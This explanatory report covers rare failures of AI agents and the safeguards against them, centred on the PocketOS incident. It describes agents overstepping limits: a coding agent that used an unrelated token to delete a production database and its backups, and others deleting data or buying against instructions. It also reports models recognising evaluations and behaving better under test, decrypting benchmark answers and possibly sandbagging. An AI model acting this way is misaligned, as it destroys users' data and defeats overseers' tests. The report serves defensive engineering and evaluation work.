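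Feynman wrote of the seal erosion model that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The designers had not meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood what was happening. The model also didn't cover gas blowing past a ring without eroding through it. NASA attributes the loss of Challenger to exhaust that leaked from a booster and burned through the skin of the fuel tank.

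Modest doubt about the managers' figure would not have corrected it enough. Someone who was 90% confident in it, and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 50 if it was wrong, would have estimated about 1 in 500, which is seven times lower than the recorded rate. The formula helps when most of the trust placed in a calculation is justified, which was not the case here.

### When real use differs from the test

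An AI system's failure rate can mislead even when it comes from a large test, because it depends on the mixture of requests in that test. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT typically varied more over the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions. The researchers also say that new applications, world events and the seasons change what users ask.

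An upper limit on failure probability from a test can still be useful if someone can bound how much real use differs from the test. If no kind of request is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the failure probability in real use is at most k times that in the test. If k is 5, 3,000 test runs without a failure support a limit of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000.

No value of k is large enough to account for requests that are missing from the test, such as the rare groups of bad prompts that small forecasts overlook. Suppose such requests make up 0.1% of real use and nobody knows how the system handles them. They could fail every time, so the upper limit on the overall failure probability can't be lower than 1 in 1,000, however many familiar requests the testers send.

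### Models that suspect a test

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. Williams and colleagues showed that GPT-5.2, when asked, can tell nearly all traditional tests from real conversations. In 1.2% of runs in one group of safety tests and 26.8% in another, it wrote in its reasoning, without being asked, that it was under evaluation. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that its models extremely rarely wrote that they were being tested. It treats the count as a lower bound on how often they recognised a test, since a model may do so without writing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models. For every model, a simple classifier using these activations scored a test prompt above a real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for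 guessing. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes test prompts from real ones, but not that this information affects what the models do.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, voiced such suspicions significantly more often than its predecessors. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, did so more than any other recent Claude model, and says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it voiced such suspicions so often.

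A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a failure probability only if it changes the outcome. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, so the size of the effect could be quite different on other tasks.

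Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices, but has hardly measured the direction of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's analysis linked internal signs of this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that readers can't tell whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

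In a simple model, a system recognises a share *a* of the tests and never fails in those, but fails at its real rate in the others. Then *n* clean runs count as only *n* × (1 - *a*). If *a* is 43%, 3,000 clean runs count as 1,710, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 570. If *a* is 99%, they count as 30, and the limit is about 1 in 10. Testers can try to lower *a* by making tests more realistic, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that measures how easily models can detect a given test.

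A model that recognises a test can distort the results in other ways too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which inflates the score. Anthropic also warns in its 2026 risk report that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

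A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour in a simulation as evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

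### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Any calculation is open to doubt partly because it may leave out failures that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate replaces some of the guesswork about these failures with evidence. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the idea at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while trying to break the Enigma cipher.

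*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, puts each one back, and asks how likely it is that the next ball will have a colour that hasn't come up yet. The Good–Turing answer is

(number of colours seen exactly once) / (number of balls drawn).

Suppose an operator sorts an agent's last 200 failures by kind. Six kinds account for 196 of them. Each of the other four failures, such as a flight booked for the wrong year, is the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 4/200, or 2%.

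The estimate works because any failure in the list can be treated as the newest. Someone who had seen only the other 199 would find it a new kind exactly when it is the only example of its kind in the list. If a kind makes up a share q of failures, the probability that it is absent from n failures and then turns up next is q(1 - q)^n. Its average contribution to the estimate is q(1 - q)^(n-1), which is nearly the same when q is small. Added up over all kinds, these differences make the estimate too high on average, by at most 1/n.

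If this agent fails on one task in 1,000, a new kind of failure should turn up about once in 50,000 tasks. Completely fixing all ten known kinds would therefore cut the failure rate to about 1 in 50,000. A calculation based only on those ten kinds would leave out the remaining failures.

The estimate is rough in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the average squared error is about 0.61/n. For 200 failures, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, more than the estimate itself. The Shuttle's two losses had different causes, so the estimated chance that a third would be of a new kind is 100%, but two cases are too few for that figure to mean much.

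The estimate also covers only the total chance of all unseen kinds of failure, a limit that *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes in most work on the subject. It can't give the chance of any particular unseen failure or show how bad one would be. If one failure in a million destroys all of a customer's data, a list of 200 failures will almost certainly look the same as if none did. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, without assumptions about how common the different kinds are, no method can reliably estimate the unseen share with an error that is small relative to its true size.

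Like other test figures, the estimate depends on the next failure coming from the same source as the recorded ones, so it is less reliable after a model update. Bursts of repeated failures also distort it. If a faulty server had repeated three of the four odd failures ten times each, only one kind of failure would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would have dropped from 2% to about 0.4%.

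The estimate also depends on how the operator sorts the failures. It is 100% if the operator treats every failure as its own kind, and zero if the operator groups the four odd cases under "other".

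## Which rules of thumb help engineers guard against rare failures in agents?

Engineers can't list every way an agent might fail, and they have good reason to doubt any tiny estimate of the chance of a disaster. They still have to decide what an agent may do, so they rely on rules of thumb instead of a full calculation. Some of these rules help people anticipate failures, and others limit the damage from failures nobody anticipated. An incident in April 2026 tested most of them.

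### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

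To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, carried it out without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, it deleted the volume holding the live database, along with the backups.

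Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the instructions it had broken. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one whether or not it is true. Also, one rule the agent quoted covers only commands for Git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it didn't literally apply to a storage volume.

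Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Crane wrote in his first post, before the recovery, that the company had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Techzine likewise reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Later accounts contradict this. On 30 April, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway said the data was back. Railway's chief executive said his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, about two days after the deletion. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says the customer has all its data.

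### Assume the agent will do whatever it can do

One rule of thumb is to treat any action that an agent's permissions allow as one it will eventually take. This planning version of Murphy's law makes sense when agents take enough actions that even rare mistakes become likely. If one in a million of an agent's actions is a mistaken deletion, a company with 100 agents, each taking 80 actions a day for 250 days, has an 86% chance of at least one in a year. A company with a single such agent has a 2% chance. The rule is a fair forecast for the first company but not the second, which may still want to follow it if the precaution is easy to take and the loss would be ruinous.

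There are many examples of agents taking destructive actions that their permissions allowed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server. Like the strange answers that spread online, these stories show that such failures happen, but not how often.

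Like the principle of plenitude, the rule is more believable for kinds of harm, such as deleting, paying, publishing or sharing private data, than for individual commands, most of which an agent will never write. A deletion command is more likely than most because it is short and common in models' training data.

"Permitted" has to mean whatever the agent's environment makes possible. Crane had not given the agent permission to delete volumes, but he had left a token where the agent could read it.

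### Rank risks by exposure times harm

Engineers can't guard equally against every kind of harm, so they need to prioritize. The expected harm from an action is its exposure times its failure probability times the harm per failure. The failure probability is usually the least certain of the three, so engineers can rank actions quickly by multiplying the other two.

| Action | Times a year | Harm if it goes wrong | Exposure times harm |
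|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer an email | 1,000,000 | $2 | $2 million |
| Issue a refund | 50,000 | $100 | $5 million |
| Delete a storage volume | 20 | $2 million | $40 million |

Deletion ranks first even though it is the rarest action. This ranking leaves out each action's failure probability, which would change the order only if the probabilities differed enough. For example, refunds would be the larger risk if the agent got them wrong more than eight times as often as deletions.

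Ranking by expected loss can mislead in two ways. First, it gives a thousand small losses the same weight as one large loss of the same total, though a company may survive the small losses and not the large one. Second, exposure is easy to miscount. For a deletion that nobody requested, the exposure is the number of steps at which the agent could have deleted something, not the number of deletions it was supposed to make. Someone ranking PocketOS's risks from a record of normal use would have counted no exposure to deletion for this token, because Crane only used it for domains.

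### Imagine that the failure has already happened

In a premortem, a method named by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has failed and asks why. This helps because people readily dismiss small probabilities. Suppose a stray token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a company's database in a given year, while a hardware fault and a malicious employee each have a 1 in 100,000 chance. All three risks look negligible until the team assumes the database is gone. The probabilities of the possible causes must then add up to 100%, and the stray token accounts for 83%, so the team knows to look there first.

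The value of a premortem is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents it prevents. At PocketOS, a premortem would probably have revealed that the database and its backups could disappear together. Crane later pointed out that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so someone who asked how both could be lost could have found the answer there. The premortem might have missed the token's excessive powers, since Crane says Railway gave no warning of them when he created the token.

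A premortem covers only the causes that the team can imagine. It can also make a detailed story feel likely, even though adding details never makes a story more probable. Teams should use premortems to collect possible causes and estimate the probabilities some other way.

### Cause faults on purpose

Engineers can test some of these causes by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking a part of the system to see how the rest copes. The reasoning is close to that of importance sampling. If a failure occurs only after some fault, then

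P(failure) = P(fault) × P(failure, given the fault).

Suppose a tool times out in one task in 10,000, and testers want to know how often the agent then does something harmful. They force a timeout in 1,000 tasks and see no harm. By the rule of three, the chance of harm after a timeout is probably below 1 in 333, so the chance that any given task leads to harm from a timeout is probably below about 1 in 3.3 million. Ordinary testing would need about ten million tasks without such harm to support the same limit. The estimate depends on knowing how often timeouts occur and on the forced timeouts resembling real ones.

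Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into the tools, the login system and the API with a probability of 20%, then divided each agent's success rate with faults by its normal success rate. Most models scored close to the maximum. They also coped well with changes to date formats or the names of data fields. They had more trouble when the user's instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, and several models did markedly worse on open-ended tasks. A team that injected only technical faults would therefore have missed the larger weakness.

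A ratio of success rates also doesn't show how an agent got past the fault. The PocketOS incident began with a login problem, one of the faults these researchers inject. An agent that stops and asks for help may fail the task, while one that finds somebody else's password may complete it. Testers should therefore check what the agent did after the fault as well as whether it completed the task.

### Treat a near miss as evidence of danger

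People often take a near miss as evidence that a system is safe, because nothing bad happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the Challenger, called this the "normalisation of deviance". Each flight that survived damage to the booster seals made the damage seem more acceptable, until NASA treated a warning sign as routine.

It is a mistake to treat a run of harmless near misses as proof of safety. If one near miss in 50 turns into an accident, ten in a row have an 82% chance of ending harmlessly, so ten harmless outcomes are weak evidence about the odds of an accident on the eleventh. They are evidence that the dangerous situation keeps arising. If it arose ten times in 10,000 tasks, the operator should expect an accident about once in 50,000 tasks, even though none has been recorded.

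Railway had a warning of this kind. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its help forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. The customer's loss was evidence that the same thing could happen to everyone else who used the API.

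The rule can mislead when the count of near misses rises because people have started reporting more of them. A manager who treats that rise as a decline in safety will discourage reporting. A near miss is also less alarming when a filter blocks a harmful command that two other safeguards would have stopped anyway, because the system is working much as its designers intended. It is more alarming when the command fails only because of a typing error, since nothing was protecting the data.

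### Grant the fewest permissions

The rule of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task requires. It has the firmest basis in probability of any rule here, because it works whatever the model writes. Crane likewise concludes that enforcement has to be in the API and the tokens, not in text that a model is supposed to obey.

The PocketOS case shows how easily people break this rule without noticing. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered narrower tokens, limited to one project or even one environment within it. He concedes that its website didn't make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed. Crane had written that the tokens couldn't be restricted at all. On either account, a customer trying to limit the damage a token could do was likely to fail.

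ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Aaron Rose, a security specialist at Check Point, who recommends giving each agent its own account and minimal access, and logging what it does. A separate account helps only if the agent can't reach anyone else's credentials, so engineers also have to search the files it can read for stray passwords and tokens.

If an agent's permissions are so narrow that it keeps stopping, someone in a hurry may give it full access. Slightly wider permissions that people will leave alone can then be safer than the minimum.

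### Make destructive actions reversible, or at least slow

Engineers can make an agent's deletions take effect only after a delay, so data is lost only if the agent deletes the wrong volume and nobody notices in time. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of deleting the wrong volume, and someone notices during a 48-hour delay 99% of the time. The yearly chance of permanent loss falls to 1 in 100,000, even if the agent itself is no more reliable.

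Railway made this change within days of the incident. It had long kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extended the delay to deletions through the API. The changelog explains why agents need the delay more than people do: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of the backups too. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so a 48-hour delay would have left him plenty of time.

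A delay protects only against the action it applies to. *Production Data Loss* (2026), another thread on Railway's forum, describes a database command that was accidentally run against a customer's live system on 22 May and removed every table. The delay on deleting volumes didn't help because the volume still existed. Protecting against this kind of loss requires keeping earlier versions of the data.

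An undo feature also has to work when someone needs it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a user who deleted a volume by mistake in July. The user managed to attach it to a service again but couldn't browse its contents, and it was still due for deletion. It held only development data, so little was at stake. Engineers can find such problems by deliberately deleting a test volume and trying to restore it.

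For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, Crane recommends a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. This works best for rare actions, because a person who has to approve 500 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

### Keep backups out of the agent's reach

A backup reduces the risk of permanent loss only when it survives whatever destroys the original. If a mistake that deletes the database also deletes the backup one time in ten, the backup can cut the chance of permanent loss from that mistake by at most a factor of ten, however reliable it is otherwise. If deleting the database with a particular token always deletes the backup too, the backup gives no protection against mistakes made with that token.

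Keeping backups on the same volume as the data creates the kind of shared weakness that undermines redundant safeguards. It is easy to overlook because the backups restore properly in an ordinary test. PocketOS's backups would have survived a programmer's mistake inside the database, but not the deletion of the volume that held them. Railway recovered the data because it still had copies that PocketOS couldn't see or control. Railway keeps "disaster backups" off-site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre.

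The age of a backup also matters. Crane's own backup was three months old, and after restoring it he spent a day filling the gaps from payment records, calendars and emails. In the 22 May case, the customer had scheduled no backups and made the only one after the accident, when the database was already empty.

### Widen deployment in stages

Engineers often release an agent in stages, checking the results from a few users before releasing it to more. The rule of three helps them choose the size of each stage. After a stage with no failures, a next stage twice as large should probably produce at most about six failures, one ten times as large at most about 30, and one 100 times as large at most about 300. The right multiple depends on how many failures the operator could cope with before stopping the release.

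Staged rollouts help most against failures that have a common cause. If a faulty update reaches 1% of a company's agents first, a failure that would have affected 10,000 of them at once affects about 100. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a test environment to real work.

Like any small test, a small rollout stage will probably miss very rare failures, and early users may ask for different things from later ones. Some damage also takes weeks to appear. If a rollout takes a month, an agent that corrupts records people read once a quarter could pass every stage before anyone notices.

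### Cap the speed of action

A cap on how fast an agent can act limits how much harm it does before someone intervenes. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. At that speed, an agent could delete about 144,000 files in the five minutes a person might take to notice and stop it. A cap of ten deletions a minute would limit it to 50.

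The cap gives people time to respond but doesn't change the chance that any particular action is wrong, so it is of no use if nobody is watching. This matters most when an agent is trying to repair its own mistake. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* predicts that agents will attempt to fix incidents they can't handle, make them worse, and only then bring in a person. Abdelwahab similarly observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

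A limit on the number of actions would not have saved PocketOS, where one command did all the damage. Engineers also need to limit how much one action can affect, such as the amount of data it can delete or money it can send. A cap can also do harm if it delays an urgent action, such as shutting off a server during an attack.

### Which rule would have stopped each step?

The table matches the steps at PocketOS to the rules.

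| Step | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent met a login problem and set out to delete a volume | Nothing reliable, since written instructions had already failed. Fault injection might have revealed the tendency |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Fewest permissions: no credentials in files the agent can read |
| A token for managing domains could delete volumes | Fewest permissions: a token limited to its purpose |
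| One command deleted the live volume at once | Delayed deletion, or confirmation by a person |
| The backups disappeared too | Backups that the same token can't reach |
| Customers had no booking records on Saturday morning | A rehearsed recovery, which would have shortened the gap |

Any one of the precautions in the second to fourth rows would probably have kept the database intact, and the one in the fifth would have made its loss much less serious. Mondaq's legal commentary *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* also blames excessive permissions, missing confirmation, badly placed backups and the lack of human approval. It compares the agent to any employee or contractor who takes a foolish shortcut on a Friday afternoon.

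Multiplying the chances that each of the four precautions was missing would be a mistake, because the gaps had a common origin. Railway had built its API for scripts that people write in advance, so the API accepted any valid token as proof that the owner wanted the command carried out. That assumption explains why there was no confirmation or delay, and it made the excessive permissions much more dangerous.

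### Why average success hides rare, severe failures

To apply these rules, engineers need evidence about how an agent fails, but the usual benchmark score measures only how often it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that manage files, both with an 80% success rate. One fails by misnaming folders, which takes seconds to correct, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

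Two agents can have the same success rate but very different losses. Suppose each attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 200. The first agent's failures cost $5 each, or $1,000 in all. The second has 198 failures that cost $5 each and two that cost $50,000 each, or about $101,000 in all. A benchmark of 100 tasks would have an 82% chance of including neither expensive failure, and if it did include one, that failure would lower the success rate no more than a $5 failure would.

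The researchers therefore propose 12 measures in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the measures capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of the normal success rate remains after tool faults, changes of format and reworded instructions |
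| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The score for consistent outcomes is (2p - 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. Both have the same average success, but an operator can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. With only five runs per task, as in this study, chance raises the scores of inconsistent agents, so one with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.2 on average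 instead of 0.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a set of general-assistant tasks and a set of simulated airline customer service tasks. Success rates rose steadily, but the combined reliability score, which averages the first three groups, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the open-ended assistant tasks.

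The measures differed widely within the overall trend. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and they often failed tasks that they had completed before. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, stated confidence levels that matched their success rates much better. On the open-ended tasks, however, they got no better at telling which particular answers were wrong. That limits the popular safeguard of having an agent hand a task to a person whenever its confidence is low.

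Newer models also broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common breach, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. These results can't rule out rare disasters. Five runs of 26 customer-service tasks make 130 trials, so even with no severe failures, the upper limit on their rate would be about 2.3%, and the true limit is higher because the trials repeat the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the breaches, and they acknowledge that this adds errors.

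They keep safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look excellent. The safety score partly repeats the problem that they want to avoid. It is

1 - (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of a breach),

where a low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits minor breaches in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits the worst kind of breach in 5%. The weights treat a destroyed database as only four times as bad as a trivial slip. An operator should therefore look at the number of severe breaches directly and set a separate limit for them.

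In their summary *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether all this would stop mattering if agents succeeded often enough. They think this would take a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% for agents that work alone where the stakes are high. At 100,000 tasks a day, that still means between 1 and 100 failures a day, and how bad those failures are would still matter.

### Refusing everything and trusting everything

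People can misapply these rules by refusing any agent that could fail, which in practice means every agent, or by trusting an agent because it hasn't failed yet.

Suppose an agent saves $2 on each task, and one kind of failure costs $5,000. The agent saves money on average if it fails in this way less than once in 2,500 tasks. If the true rate is one in a million, refusing to use it for a million tasks gives up $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $5,000, so the mere possibility of failure is a bad reason to refuse.

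Suppose the agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a failure and someone wants to release it. The rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 1 in 333, at which failures would cost about $15 per task to save $2. Showing that the agent is worth using would take about 7,500 tasks without a failure. The same mistake happened with Railway's API. Abdelwahab writes that scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated command immediately. People had chosen most of those scripts' commands in advance, so the API's record was a poor guide to what would happen once agents began choosing the commands.

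The rules for limiting damage make both mistakes less likely by reducing the size of the loss. If delayed deletion reduces the $5,000 loss to $50, the agent is worth using as long as it fails less than once in 25 tasks, and about 75 tasks without a failure are enough to support that. Rabanser and colleagues apply similar reasoning to supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

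The averages in this example assume that the company survives its losses. If one failure would end the business, as Crane had reason to fear for two days, a favourable average is not enough to justify the risk. The owner should either make that failure impossible or keep its probability far below the break-even figure.
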